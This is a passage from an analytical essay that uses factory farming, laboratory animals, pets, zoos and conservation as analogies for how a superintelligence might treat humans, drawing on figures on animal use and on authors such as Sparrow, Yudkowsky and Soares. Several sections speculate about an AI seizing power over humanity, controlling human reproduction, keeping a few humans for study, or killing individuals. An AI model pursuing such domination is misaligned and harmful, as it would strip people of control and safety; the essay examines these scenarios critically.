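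Welfare Footprint Institute's *The Better Chicken Commitment* estimates that a slower-growing breed would spare each broiler about 33 hours of Disabling pain, a 66% reduction. An ordinary broiler's total would then be about 50 hours, and similar arithmetic gives roughly 300 hours of Hurtful pain. These totals include a share of the mother's pain from hunger. A fast-growing breeding hen suffers at least 2,000 hours of Disabling pain from hunger, which adds about 14 hours for each of her roughly 140 chicks. Subtracting the mother's share leaves about 35 hours of Disabling pain and 270 of Hurtful pain for the broiler itself, out of about 700 waking hours.

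These figures depend on the assumption that sleeping birds feel no pain. They overstate the total by counting an hour twice when a bird has two kinds of pain at once, and understate it by leaving out infections, skin sores and muscle disease.

The 50-hour estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor. Rethink Priorities' *Interrater reliability of the Cumulative Pain Framework* tested the method by asking three animal welfare scientists to redo four of the Institute's estimates from the same references. In most comparisons, a value inside one scientist's range was more likely than not to fall outside another's, which suggests that the ranges were too narrow. The Institute's estimates were mostly lower than the scientists', so it doesn't seem to have exaggerated. But the scientists agreed less about the severity of long-lasting problems than of brief ones, and none of the four estimates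 covered lameness, which the Institute considers the worst problem for the average broiler.

### When is a life worse than no life?

A life is worse than no life for the one who lives it if the bad in it outweighs the good. If this is true of most broiler chickens, breeding more of them makes things worse.

We can't tell from the hours of pain alone whether that is true of broilers, because nobody has measured how good the rest of their time is or how much worse Disabling pain is than Hurtful pain. Suppose an hour of Disabling pain is as bad as five hours of Hurtful pain. The broiler's pain then adds up to about 445 hours of Hurtful pain, and it has about 395 other waking hours. For its life to break even, each of those other hours would have to make up for slightly more than an hour of Hurtful pain, on average. That seems unlikely for a bird that spends most of them sitting on litter in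 a crowded shed. If Disabling pain is only twice as bad as Hurtful pain, each other hour would have to make up for about 0.9 hours of Hurtful pain, which is still a lot to expect.

According to Faunalytics' *The Unintended Consequences Of Slow-Growing Chickens*, slower-growing breeds suffer much less severe pain, but producing the same amount of meat would take 48% more birds. Whether the extra lives count for or against switching breeds depends on whether they are worth living.

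One objection is that a chicken that never exists can't be better off, so it makes no sense to compare a life with no life. In the 1890s, the critic Leslie Stephen joked that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig. Henry Salt, an animal rights campaigner, replied that an animal that doesn't exist has no interests at all. If Salt is right, breeding a pig does it no favor, but it also seems wrong to say that a suffering broiler would have been better off never hatching. His reply is still compatible with the more modest claim that if a life would be mostly misery, that is a reason not to create it, even if nobody benefits.

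Another objection is that broilers struggle to stay alive, but this is weak evidence about whether their lives are worth living. Evolution would make almost any animal flee from danger, however bad its life was, because animals that didn't flee left fewer young.

For a species' fate to be worse than extinction, the bad conditions must also last. Extinction is permanent, while a population that survives a terrible century might have much better ones afterwards. Some people think a species has intrinsic value beyond the welfare of its members, and they might prefer even permanent misery to extinction.

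Humans differ from chickens in ways that could make such a fate less likely. People can say whether they want to go on living, and some in terrible conditions say they do. If people found life unbearable, they could also stop having children. An AI would probably have to control human reproduction, as farmers control chickens' reproduction, to keep a miserable human population going.

### The inference from farms to AI

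Someone who expects a superintelligence to treat humans as people treat broilers needs roughly the following argument.

1. A powerful agent finds some use for a weaker being.
2. The cheapest way to get what it wants ignores that being's welfare.
3. Nothing makes the agent pay more than the cheapest price.
4. So the agent causes suffering on whatever scale it needs the product.

The argument's main strength is that it requires no malice, and broilers show that all three premises can be true together. But the first premise is hard to defend for an AI. Chickens supply meat and eggs, and for most of history people had no other way to get them. An AI doesn't eat, and human bodies would be a poor source of almost anything else it might want. A resting adult gives off about 100 watts of heat and needs about as much energy in food. Crops capture roughly 1% of the sunlight that falls on them, while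 solar panels capture about 20%, so an AI that wanted power would get much more of it by replacing the crops with panels.

Robots could eventually replace human workers too. An AI that kept people for their approval wouldn't necessarily make their lives bad, since contented people would probably approve more readily than miserable ones.

The second premise is also weaker for an AI. Chicken breeders had to start with an evolved animal whose muscles could outgrow its bones and that could feel the resulting pain. An AI that designed its own tools could presumably avoid such mismatches. It might also build workers that couldn't suffer, though nobody knows whether a capable mind can work without something like pain.

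The third premise depends on how many AIs there are. Competing AIs could undercut one another as chicken companies do, but a single superintelligence would have no rivals to force it to cut costs.

### Precedent or passing phase?

Some writers nonetheless see factory farming as a warning about "s-risks", which are risks of suffering on a vastly larger scale than anything so far. Tobias Baumann, who has written a book about s-risks, calls them "incidental" when an efficient way to reach some goal happens to cause suffering, as it does in factory farming. Such suffering could occur even if an AI had no use for human bodies, because the victims could be digital minds that humans or AIs create to do work.

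Lewis Bollard, writing as the farm animal welfare officer at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, summarises pessimists' fears about AI: that people will spread factory farming across the galaxy, that AI systems will lock in present attitudes to animals forever, and that people will exploit sentient AIs as they have exploited livestock. He doubts that anyone would take farms into space, since they would be a cumbersome way to feed a colony and the colonists might be digital beings who don't eat. But he takes the danger to digital minds seriously. He guesses that people would treat them well if they seemed human, like an upload of a friend, and badly if they seemed more like animals, as the "back-end cogs in a server farm" might.

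Digital workers are a better analogy to farmed chickens than humans are. A digital worker would exist because somebody wanted its output, and its owner could copy it millions of times, so the first premise would hold from the start. Whether such a worker could feel anything is much less certain than whether a chicken can.

The opposing view is that something cheaper would replace animal farming once superintelligence exists. Farmers can make animals only so efficient, because a chicken uses some of its feed to stay alive and grow feathers and bones. Bollard thinks AI could do much better by arranging animal, plant and fungal cells into food that people like more. A superintelligence that could build self-copying factories could presumably make meat for less than any farm.

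Substitution could still be slow in the years before that. Florida and several other US states have banned the sale of meat grown from cells, and such laws can protect farmers from cheaper competitors for a while. Bollard is pessimistic about the near term because the meat industry has quickly adopted technology that raises output and mostly avoided technology that only helps the animals. For example, one Microsoft system helped a shrimp farm produce 50% more per acre, presumably by packing them more tightly. He also points out that the world is already rich enough to end factory farming but has chosen not to. A superintelligence that made everyone richer might therefore do little for chickens unless it also made the alternatives cheaper or changed what people wanted.

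Substitution is a strong argument against expecting an AI to farm humans, but being replaced would benefit humans much less than it would benefit chickens. If meat from cells became cheaper than chicken, farmers would hatch fewer broilers, which would be an improvement if broilers' lives are worse than no life. Humans are already alive, and most want to keep living. An AI with no use for them would have no reason to farm them, but also no practical reason to leave them the land they live on.

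## Animals kept for scientific research

An AI with no use for human bodies might still want to learn from humans, as people learn from laboratory animals. Researchers value a mouse in a cancer study for what it can reveal about cancer. They give it clean bedding, steady warmth and filtered air because illness or stress could distort the results. Any further protection depends mostly on the law. When the study ends, researchers usually kill the mouse, often because they need to examine its organs.

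Some research animals survive. NZAVS's *Animals Used in NZ for Science in 2019* (2020), from a group that campaigns against animal experiments, reports that 34% of the 315,574 animals in New Zealand's count died. The rate is probably that low because many were farm animals that could return to their herds. Animals can also survive if researchers need something their bodies replace, such as blood. British researchers carried out 12,101 experimental procedures on horses in 2025, mainly to collect blood for laboratory products, but only 100 of the horses were being used for the first time, according to the Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026).

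### How many animals

Nobody counts research animals worldwide. The best estimate is 192.1 million for 2015. It combines national figures from 37 countries, adjusted to match European definitions, with predictions for another 142 countries based on the volume of scientific publications. Of the total, 79.9 million animals were used in experiments and other procedures, compared with 58.3 million in 2005. The rest were killed for tissue, bred to maintain genetically modified strains, or bred and never used. Few countries record those groups, so the total is rough, but people slaughter more than 400 times as many land animals for food.

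British researchers carried out 2.54 million procedures on animals in 2025, the fewest since the present law was passed in 1986. A procedure counts if it might cause at least as much pain or distress as a properly given injection. Only 52% of the procedures were experiments, and the rest were for breeding genetically altered animals. Severe procedures made up 1.3% of the experiments, down from 3.4% a year earlier.

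The European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals in procedures* (2026) reports that the EU and Norway used 7.97 million animals in 2023, 9.6% fewer than in 2018. Mice were 45% of them. Severe procedures made up 8.7% of all uses. That share depends heavily on which experiments a country does, so it doesn't show that European researchers are crueller than British ones.

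Official counts also depend on which animals the law covers. Speaking of Research's *2019 US Animal Use Statistics* (2021) reports 797,546 animals in American research, but this total leaves out most mice, rats and fish because the Animal Welfare Act doesn't cover them. European counts of animals used in procedures leave out surplus animals. In 2017, breeders and laboratories in the EU killed about 12.6 million animals without using them. Many were the wrong sex or had the wrong genes for the planned experiment. They could feel as much as the animals that researchers used, but they had no value as sources of information.

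### Replacement, reduction and refinement

In 1959, the zoologist William Russell and the microbiologist Rex Burch proposed three principles that still guide most laws on animal research.

- Replacement means getting the information without live animals, for example from human cells or a computer model.
- Reduction means getting the same information from fewer animals, often through better experimental design.
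- Refinement means causing less pain and distress to the animals that researchers still use, for example by giving painkillers or ending a study sooner.

The three principles don't require the purpose of an experiment to be justified, and a scientist could follow them perfectly and still kill every animal. A 2010 EU directive therefore adds another test. Authorities may approve a project only if the expected benefits outweigh the expected harm to the animals. They must also check that the project needs animals and applies the three principles.

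Enforcement is uneven. The European Commission's *Union overview on the implementation of Directive 2010/63/EU* (2024) lists 363 bodies that evaluate projects, and warns that authorities with few applications have little chance to build expertise. Only about 30% of approved projects had to be assessed later for what they achieved and how much the animals suffered. In the United States, committees at each institution review experiments, and the Animal Welfare Act requires researchers to consider alternatives to painful procedures. Other federal rules protect many of the mice and rats that the Act excludes.

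Animals can remain in use for years after a replacement becomes available. One way to make antibodies is to inject a mouse with antibody-producing tumour cells and drain the fluid that swells its abdomen. Laboratories can grow the cells in culture instead, and British laboratories reported no use of the mouse method in 2025. The EU still recorded 35,981 uses in 2023, of which 98.5% were in France and 95% were severe. Drug makers have also injected rabbits with samples of a product to see whether it causes a fever. Alternatives were available for most such tests by 2023, but the EU still recorded 17,770 uses of animals for them that year, 40% fewer than in 2018.

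Alternatives to animals can reduce the number used in a particular test without reducing the total, because people keep asking new questions. Faunalytics' *How Many Animals Are Used In Research?* reports that Canada's count rose from about 2 million in 1985 to 3.7 million in 2024, despite decades of progress on alternatives. In the EU, the use of animals to meet safety laws fell 35% between 2018 and 2023, but tests of industrial chemicals rose 41%. The European Commission suggests this may be because regulators reviewed companies' old safety files and asked for missing data.

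### The retirement of research chimpanzees

American laboratories bred many chimpanzees in the 1980s to study HIV. The virus infected them but almost never made them ill, so they were poor stand-ins for human patients. By the late 1990s, laboratories held about 1,500 chimpanzees, many of which were not being used in experiments. Killing the surplus would have been the cheapest option, since a chimpanzee can live for 50 years, but an expert panel advised against it in 1997. In 2000, Congress passed a law that set up a federal sanctuary system, whose main site is Chimp Haven in Louisiana.

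In 2011, the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, reviewed whether research still needed chimpanzees. Its committee proposed that medical researchers use them only if no other method would work, they could not ethically do the study on people, and not doing the study would seriously slow progress against a dangerous disease. Most existing studies did not meet these conditions. The committee split over whether chimpanzees were still necessary for developing a hepatitis C vaccine.

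The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, accepted the findings. In 2013 it announced that it would retire about 310 of its chimpanzees and keep up to 50 in reserve in case a study needed them. Over the next two years, it received one application to use the reserve, which the applicants withdrew. In 2015, the government extended endangered-species protection to captive chimpanzees, which made invasive experiments on them harder. The NIH gave up the reserve later that year.

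Retirement was slow, and some chimpanzees died before they could move to the sanctuary. In 2019, the NIH decided that 44 animals at a facility in New Mexico were too frail for the journey. A federal judge ruled in 2022 that the law required the agency to send them anyway.

People became willing to protect chimpanzees from experiments mostly after researchers had found other ways to answer most of the questions they had used chimpanzees to study. But the lack of scientific need alone doesn't explain why the chimpanzees went to a sanctuary, since laboratories kill surplus mice. Many Americans cared about chimpanzees, and there were few enough of them for the government to afford their care. Sympathy has done much less for macaques, which researchers still find useful. British procedures on monkeys rose by 15% in 2025, to 2,236, and 88% were done to satisfy regulators.

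### The plans of 2025

Governments have since tried to speed up replacement. In April 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a plan to make animal studies the exception in drug safety testing within three to five years, starting with antibody drugs. Congress had already removed the legal requirement for animal tests in 2022. In July 2025, the National Institutes of Health said it would stop issuing calls for research proposals limited to animal studies. In December, the FDA issued draft guidance that would let makers of some antibody drugs shorten or skip long tests on monkeys. None of these steps banned animal experiments.

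Britain's strategy, published in November 2025, set early deadlines for ending several tests, but Home Office figures for that year show that researchers had already mostly stopped doing them. They did no fever tests on rabbits for drug standards and no skin or eye irritation tests to meet British rules. They used 31 mice to test whether substances cause skin allergies. They also carried out 93 forced swim tests, in which a mouse has to swim and can't get out of the water. The strategy aims to end the use of this test as a model of depression, but 53 of the 93 tests used a water maze that measures memory.

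The targets for dogs and monkeys are harder. Britain wants to cut the use of these animals in studies of how the body absorbs and clears drugs by at least 35% by 2030. The Home Office doesn't yet publish separate figures for those studies, but the total number of procedures on dogs rose by 9% in 2025. The strategy was published only a few weeks before the end of that year, so the rise is little evidence of whether it will work.

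### Would an AI keep humans to study them?

Some people hope that a superintelligence would preserve humans for what it could learn from them. Humans are the only known example of evolution producing a technological civilisation. A superintelligence that expected to meet aliens might study humans to work out what evolved minds tend to want. It might also be interested in its own origins. Humans would then be useful even to an AI that gave their interests no weight, and killing them all would destroy evidence it might need later.

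Elon Musk has made a related argument for his company xAI's approach. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes the plan as building an AI that cares most about truth and curiosity, in the hope that it will value humans because they generate truths and are interesting.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would be curious in this sense. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they argue that an AI could learn about the world without anything like fascination, just as chess programs win without feeling any drive to win. They may well be right, but the hope doesn't depend on fascination. About two-thirds of British experiments on rats are for regulatory testing, which regulators require because they want to know whether a drug is safe, even if rats don't interest them.

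Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger reply is that even an AI that wanted to study minds could almost certainly find a more informative use for the matter and energy that humans take up. It could design minds itself and change one feature at a time. Researchers already do something similar with mice, and 43% of the mice in European experiments are genetically altered. But a designed mind would be poor evidence of what evolution produces by itself, so an AI might have a reason to keep some humans, at least until it could simulate them accurately.

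If a superintelligence kept humans for research, the animal record is mixed on how long that reason would last. The NIH kept a reserve of chimpanzees for future studies, but almost nobody proposed any. The African clawed frog has stayed useful for much longer. Laboratories began using it for pregnancy tests in the 1930s, because a female frog lays eggs after being injected with a pregnant woman's urine. Chemical kits replaced the frogs in the 1960s, but by then biologists had found them ideal for studying embryos. European researchers still used 9,310 of these and closely related frogs in 2023. A superintelligence might also keep finding new questions about humans, but it could answer them much faster than human scientists would.

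Even an AI with a lasting interest in humans might not need to keep them alive. Laboratories store many mouse strains as frozen sperm or embryos, because a freezer costs much less than cages and staff. They still keep other strains alive, and about a million of Britain's animal procedures in 2025 were done to maintain existing genetically altered lines. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI interested in history might preserve human brains or keep a digital record of how their atoms were arranged. The most plausible way they can imagine humans living on, which they don't consider a happy ending, is that distant aliens buy a copy of the record and run digital humans for their own purposes.

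If an AI needed living humans, it would probably need far fewer than eight billion, and it would have little reason to make their lives good. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that valued humans for some trait would clone or breed the people who had most of it and keep them on as few resources as possible, as farmers do with hens. The way laboratories treat mice supports this prediction. Researchers inbreed mice for many generations until the animals are almost genetically identical, because differences between individuals make results harder to interpret. They also keep the mice in small, uniform cages. Laws limit what researchers may do to these mice, but only because enough people care about mice to pass them.

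Fieldwork is a more hopeful model. Captivity changes how animals behave, so scientists who want to know how chimpanzees normally live have followed wild groups for decades and mostly left them alone. An AI that wanted to understand human societies might need a large population living in ordinary towns and making its own decisions. Those people could have much better lives than laboratory mice. But field researchers often don't treat injuries or break up fights, because helping would change what they came to observe, and an AI studying how a civilisation copes with a plague would have the same reason to withhold the cure.

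## Pets and zoo animals

The retired chimpanzees at Chimp Haven are no longer useful to laboratories, but people pay for their food because they care about the animals. Most pet owners keep their animals for much the same reason. A dog may also deter burglars, but few owners would replace theirs with a better alarm. Zoos have mixed motives, since they earn money from visitors but also keep some species to save them. A superintelligence with no practical use for humans might still keep them because it liked them or found them interesting.

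### Pets, strays and shelters

Americans had 87.3 million pet dogs and 76.3 million pet cats in 2025, according to an American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA) survey reported in Petfood Industry's *US pet population remains stable as cats close the gap*. They had 52.9 million dogs in 1996, according to AVMA's *Chart of the month*. *Facts & Figures* (2026), from the European pet food industry's trade body, FEDIAF, gives 91 million dogs and 111 million cats for 41 European countries in 2024. The most recent worldwide estimate found for *The relative benefits for environmental sustainability of vegan diets*, from 2018, was 471 million pet dogs and 373 million pet cats.

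These figures depend heavily on how researchers conduct their surveys. *Understanding Companion Animal Demographics* (Rowan and Kartal, 2026) reports that estimates for Britain rose from 9.0 to 12.5 million dogs, and from 7.5 to 12.2 million cats, when an annual survey switched from face-to-face interviews to online questions. Estimates for cats are especially uncertain. One American survey implied about 120 million pet cats in 2020, almost twice the AVMA's figure.

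Hundreds of millions of dogs and cats live outside homes. WellBeing International's *Global Dog Populations* estimates that about 300 million of the world's roughly 800 million dogs live on the street, though some have owners who give them a little care. For cats, the best figures come from a study of only 20 countries, sponsored by the pet food company Mars. Petfood Industry reports that the study found 203 million cats and 143 million dogs on the streets, and another 16 million animals in shelters.

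American shelters and rescues took in 5.8 million dogs and cats in 2025 and killed about 597,000, according to ASPCA's *U.S. Animal Shelter Statistics*. ASPCA's *Shelter Animals Count Releases 2025 Annual Data Report* (2026) gives 757,000 "non-live outcomes", which presumably include animals that died in care.

Shelters used to kill far more animals: 13.5 million in 1973, by Rowan and Kartal's estimate, or about a fifth of all the dogs and cats in the country. The two figures come from different sources, but that could not explain a fall of more than 90%. A drop in unwanted litters probably explains much of it. American households acquired 15.3 million cats under a year old in 1986 and 7.6 million in 2016.

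### What affection permits

Owners reduced unwanted litters mostly by sterilising their pets. This kept many animals out of shelters, but it also means people who love their dogs routinely decide whether those dogs will ever have puppies. They also decide when a dog goes outside and which other dogs it meets. Owners can give up a dog they no longer want, and owners surrendered about 30% of the animals that entered American shelters in 2025. In Britain and the United States, an owner can legally have a healthy dog put down, although many vets would refuse.

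People also determine how many dogs there are. Americans keep about 239 dogs per 1,000 people, and Swedes 80 to 90. Rowan and Kartal say nobody knows why the rates differ so much or why they have stayed so steady in many countries. People in crowded places keep fewer dogs per person, so scarce space seems to limit even people who like dogs.

### Flat-faced dogs

Steven Bartlett's French bulldog, from the Hinton interview, belongs to a breed with serious health problems. Breeders shortened the breed's muzzle because many people find a flat, babyish face appealing. The soft tissue inside the head did not shrink to match, so it can block the airway. Vets call this brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome, or BOAS. Affected dogs struggle to breathe, especially in hot weather or when they run.

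In *French Bulldogs differ to other dogs in the UK*, O'Neill, Packer and colleagues (2021) compared the breed's overall health with that of other dogs. They used the 2016 veterinary records of 2,781 French bulldogs and 21,850 other dogs, and adjusted for differences such as age and sex.

| Condition | French bulldogs | Other dogs | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOAS | 5.5% | 0.2% | 30.9 |
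| Skin fold dermatitis | 2.2% | 0.2% | 11.2 |
| Difficulty giving birth | 1.3% | 0.1% | 9.1 |
| Obesity | 1.3% | 7.2% | 0.3 |
| Any disorder | 63.4% | 66.1% | 0.89 |

The odds of a diagnosis of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS) were 30.9 times as high for French bulldogs as for other dogs. Of the 43 common disorders in the study, French bulldogs had higher odds of 20 and lower odds of 11. They were slightly less likely than other dogs to have at least one disorder, but that measure ignores severity, so an overgrown nail counts the same as a blocked airway.

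The records probably understate the breathing problems, because they include only dogs whose vets recorded a diagnosis that year. In *A cross-sectional study into the prevalence and conformational risk factors of BOAS*, researchers listened to each dog's throat before and after a three-minute run, which should catch many milder cases. The records also contain little information about old age, since half of the French bulldogs were younger than about 18 months and only 36 were eight or older. *Epidemiological associations between brachycephaly and upper respiratory tract disorders in dogs* found that bulldogs, French bulldogs and pugs lived shorter lives than three other fairly small breeds.

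Publicity about these problems has not put buyers off. New registrations of French bulldogs with Britain's Kennel Club rose from 1,521 in 2009 to 33,661 in 2019. O'Neill and colleagues note that owners of flat-faced dogs often admit that the breeds have serious health problems, but are deeply attached to their dogs and tend to buy the same breed again. Many owners pay for surgery to help their dogs breathe, but their attachment to the breed's looks keeps up demand for puppies with the same problem.

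Laws may do more than buyers have to protect dogs and cats from exaggerated physical features that harm them. According to Humane World for Animals, the European Union agreed in 2025 to prohibit practices that promote such features.

### How zoos choose and breed their animals

Zoos have room for only a small share of the world's species. Regional zoo associations advise their members on which ones to keep, based on how threatened a species is, whether a captive population would help it, and whether keepers know how to breed it. Zoos also need visitors, most of whom would rather see a tiger than a frog. Large mammals therefore get a lot of the space, although about 41% of amphibian species are threatened with extinction, compared with roughly a quarter of mammals.

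Inbreeding is the main long-term danger for a species in zoos. A population loses about 1/(2N) of its remaining genetic diversity each generation, where N is the effective number of breeding animals. N is usually well below the head count, because some animals never breed and a few have most of the young. Zoos commonly aim to keep 90% of the wild population's diversity for 100 years. For an animal with a ten-year generation, that is ten generations, so N has to be about 48. If N is a third of the head count, zoos need roughly 150 animals between them. For a small mammal with a two-year generation, they would need about 700.

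No single zoo can keep 150 rhinos, so zoos manage their animals as one population. A coordinator keeps a studbook of every animal's parents and uses it to calculate each animal's mean kinship, which is its average relatedness to the whole population. Animals with low mean kinship carry genes that few others have, so the coordinator recommends breeding them first. This may mean sending a male across a continent to a female at another zoo.

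An AI that wanted to preserve humanity in this sense would not need many people. A human generation lasts about 25 years, so a century would bring only four rounds of lost genetic diversity. Fewer than a hundred carefully paired people would be enough to meet the zoos' standard.

### Przewalski's horse

Przewalski's horse is native to the steppes of Central Asia. Around 1900, animal dealers paid hunters to catch foals for European collectors, and the hunters often killed adult horses to get them. The last confirmed sightings in the wild were in Mongolia in the late 1960s. Hunting, harsh winters and competition with livestock for water and pasture probably all contributed to its disappearance from the wild. Zoos and private parks then held the only known survivors.

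Every Przewalski's horse alive today descends from 12 wild-caught horses and at least one domestic mare. Thirteen founders should carry about 96% of their source population's genetic diversity, but the horses lost much more diversity afterwards, because some founders left few descendants and only 31 captive horses remained at the end of the Second World War. Owners also bred close relatives together for decades, and inbred foals were more likely to die young. In the 1970s, zoos began to exchange horses to slow the damage. Scientists have since cloned a stallion from cells frozen in 1980, hoping to bring back some of the lost variation.

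The first horses returned to Mongolia in 1992. They lived in large enclosures to get used to the climate before keepers released them. The harsh winter of 2009–10 killed about two-thirds of the herd in the Gobi. But horses had already settled at another site too, and several hundred now live free in Mongolia.

People saved Przewalski's horse out of affection and curiosity. Nobody needed it for work or meat, and people who wanted a wild horse did not see domestic ones as a substitute. The horses later regained most of their autonomy, which hardly any pet does. They could return to the wild because the steppe was still there and Mongolians wanted them back. An AI that kept a few humans in captivity could release them later only if it had left them somewhere to live.

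### Surplus animals

On 9 February 2014, staff at Copenhagen Zoo shot a healthy young giraffe named Marius, dissected him in front of visitors and fed much of him to the lions. His genes were already common in the European breeding programme, so keeping him would have taken space from a giraffe with rarer genes. Other zoos had offered to take him, and thousands of people had signed petitions to save him.

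The killing was unusual mainly because it was public. The director of Europe's zoo association estimated at the time that its members killed 3,000 to 5,000 animals a year to manage their populations, counting everything from tadpoles to giraffes. In July 2025, Nuremberg Zoo killed 12 healthy baboons after the group outgrew its enclosure and the zoo failed to find them other homes.

American zoos rely more on contraception than Copenhagen Zoo, which prefers to let its animals breed because raising young is a large part of their natural behaviour and contraceptives can have side effects. Both policies have drawbacks for the animals, and the keepers choose between them. Zoos used kinship calculations to help save Przewalski's horse, and Copenhagen Zoo used the same kind of calculation to class Marius the giraffe as surplus. Protecting a species through a breeding programme can therefore conflict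 with protecting a particular animal.

### Would a kind superintelligence still be our master?

Minsky thought humans would be lucky to become pets. The philosopher Robert Sparrow disagrees, arguing in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) that even a superintelligence that treated people well would take away their freedom.

Sparrow relies on a view of freedom called republicanism, and in particular on the work of Philip Pettit. Republicanism is more demanding than the familiar view that people are free as long as nobody stops them from doing what they want. Pettit says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the stronger party to take account of the other's interests, as the other understands them. On this view, someone whose master never gives orders is still unfree, because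 the master could start tomorrow.

Sparrow's argument then takes only a few steps.

1. A superintelligence could interfere in almost any human choice.
2. Humans would have no effective way to stop it or remove it from power.
3. So it would dominate them, even if it never chose to harm them.
4. People who live under domination are not free.

Russell proposes building an AI that asks people what they want and then does it. Sparrow replies that a government also has to listen to its citizens, but that they are free only because they can overthrow it if it stops. Humans could not overthrow a superintelligence. He accepts that they might stay free if it were designed so that it could never want to act against them. But he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit, and warns that locking in an AI's motives could also lock in a mistake about human interests.

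Sparrow also expects people to behave like pets. People living at a machine's mercy would have reason to flatter it, unlike citizens of a free republic, who can look one another in the eye. He concludes that anyone who takes superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to research AI at all.

The history of shelters supports his account of what pets lack. Dogs are much safer in American shelters than they were in 1973, but they did nothing to bring that about and could not stop people from reversing it.

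### Is the loss of freedom worth it?

Some people would accept the bargain. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak has said he would like people to be "the family pet". *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* argues that individual humans could thrive in a world dominated by AI because they would share in its enormous wealth. Someone dying of cancer or living under a brutal dictator might reasonably value a cure or a kinder ruler more than republican freedom. Sparrow himself allows that there could be circumstances in which humans should agree to become an AI's pets. But humans could not reverse the decision if the AI changed, and people who wanted the bargain would be making it for everyone else.

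Luck (2024) objects in *Freedom, AI and God* that anyone who accepts Sparrow's reasoning should also hope that God does not exist, because even a perfectly good God could interfere in any human choice and nobody could overthrow him. Many people would find that conclusion hard to accept. Luck also imagines that humans grow decadent and decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten them. In that case, an AI that could overrule them would be better than one that could not. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with somebody being able to stop them when stopping them is right. Parents have this kind of power over their children, and few people think parents should lose it.

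This is a good reply to anyone who thinks domination is always wrong, but it helps only if the AI is reliably good, and Luck says he isn't particularly confident that a friendly AI would be. Parents are also a more reassuring example than pet owners, because children grow up and other adults can step in if their parents abuse them.

Another reply is that people already depend on powers they do not control. On the blog thezvi, one reader complained that the humans in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels are pets, because they cannot hold the superintelligent Minds that run their society to account. Another answered that people give up freedom and control all the time. An airline passenger cannot fly the plane, and a small country cannot stop a nuclear power from destroying it.

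The passenger is a weak example because courts and regulators can punish an airline, and pilots usually want to land safely too. The small country is a better one. Allies and the other nuclear powers give it some protection, but its citizens may have no real control over any of them. By Sparrow's standard, those citizens are already partly unfree, yet most of them still have lives they value. A superintelligence with no rivals would leave people much less free in this sense.

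Sparrow is right that kindness would not restore people's freedom in his sense, but he does not show that losing it would outweigh every possible benefit. His case is strongest if people can still choose not to build a superintelligence. If somebody is going to build one anyway, a friendly one is clearly better than an indifferent one, just as a stray is usually better off in a good home.

Even an affectionate AI might not care about everyone. Most people who adore their own dogs do very little for the world's roughly 300 million street dogs. An AI that was attached to particular people, such as its makers or its users, might likewise neglect the rest. One that cared about humanity as a species might preserve it for millions of years but still be willing to kill individual people, as Copenhagen Zoo killed Marius, a healthy young giraffe, because his genes were already common in its breeding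 programme.

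## Conservation and why humans spare wild nature

Breeding programmes like the one that had no room for Marius exist partly to return animals to the wild. Conservation protects wild species and the places where they live, and it usually leaves animals much more autonomy than a zoo can. Of all the ways humans treat animals, it is probably the one people would most like a superintelligence to copy, but some of the human reasons for it would not apply to a machine.

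### Reasons to spare nature

One reason humans spare wild nature is that it is useful to them. The OECD's *The biodiversity finance landscape and policy context* lists pollination, fertile soil, clean water and carbon storage among the services that economies depend on. New York City gets most of its drinking water from forested hills to the north. In the 1990s it bought land there and paid farmers to pollute less, because a filtration plant would have cost several billion dollars. The city protected the forests for their clean water, so a cheap enough plant could have removed that reason. Robots could similarly end an AI's need for human workers.

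People also protect places because they are beautiful or fun to visit. When Congress created Yellowstone National Park in 1872, it called the park a "pleasuring-ground" for the people. *The global distribution of protected areas* (Baldi et al.) puts cultural and spiritual motives first in a historical list of reasons for protection, and notes that these motives favour remarkable scenery. Americans, for example, protected geysers and canyons decades before they made the Everglades, a vast Florida wetland, a national park. An AI that had learned from human writing might enjoy people in a comparable way. But it might be just as selective about which people it kept, or be satisfied with recordings of them.

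National pride has also encouraged conservation. Nineteenth-century Americans had no medieval cathedrals to show Europeans, so they boasted about their mountains and giant trees instead. China has made the panda a national symbol and lends pandas to foreign zoos. This kind of pride depends on having someone to impress, and a single superintelligence would have no rivals. Several AIs might compete over whose humans were doing best, but only if they already considered thriving humans something to admire.

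Some people think it is wrong to wipe out a species, even a useless one. In 1978, the US Supreme Court stopped work on a nearly finished dam in Tennessee because it threatened the snail darter, a fish about three inches long that nobody ate or sold. A federal committee nicknamed the "God Squad" then refused to exempt the dam from the Endangered Species Act, partly because finishing it wasn't worth the cost. Congress exempted it anyway in 1979. The fish survived only because biologists had moved some to other rivers and later found more elsewhere. Moral concern would be the best of these reasons for an AI to spare humans, because it would still apply if the AI found a substitute for whatever humans provide. Whether an AI would have such concern depends on its training, and the dam case shows that it can lose to a project of doubtful value.

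Finally, people leave many places alone because they have little use for them. An AI could easily do the same, since this requires no goodwill, but it might want different places than people do. Sunny deserts suit solar panels and cold regions make it easier to cool computers, so a cloudy valley full of wheat might be safe for longer than the Sahara. The protection would end as soon as the AI found a use for the valley.

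### Where the parks are

Protected and conserved areas covered 18.45% of land and inland waters and 10.03% of the sea in August 2026, according to the official figures in Protected Planet's *Discover the world’s protected and conserved areas*. These figures include places that people manage for other purposes in ways that also conserve nature. UA.News' *COP17 in Yerevan*, citing the environmental news site Mongabay, puts the share of land and inland waters at 18.7% in October. Governments have promised to conserve 30% of land and inland waters and 30% of the sea by 2030.

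Protected areas reached 10% of the sea in April 2026, six years after the deadline for an earlier promise. According to IUCN's *World reaches milestone for nature* (2026), they covered only 1.66% of the high seas, which no country controls and which make up more than 60% of the ocean's surface. Designating an area as protected also doesn't by itself stop fishing there. The 2024 official review found that only 1.3% of the ocean was in protected areas with a reported assessment of how well they were managed.

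Ecologists have long suspected that governments mostly protect "rock and ice". In *High and Far*, Joppa and Pfaff (2009) tested this in 147 countries by dividing each country into one-kilometre squares and checking which features predicted that a square would be protected.

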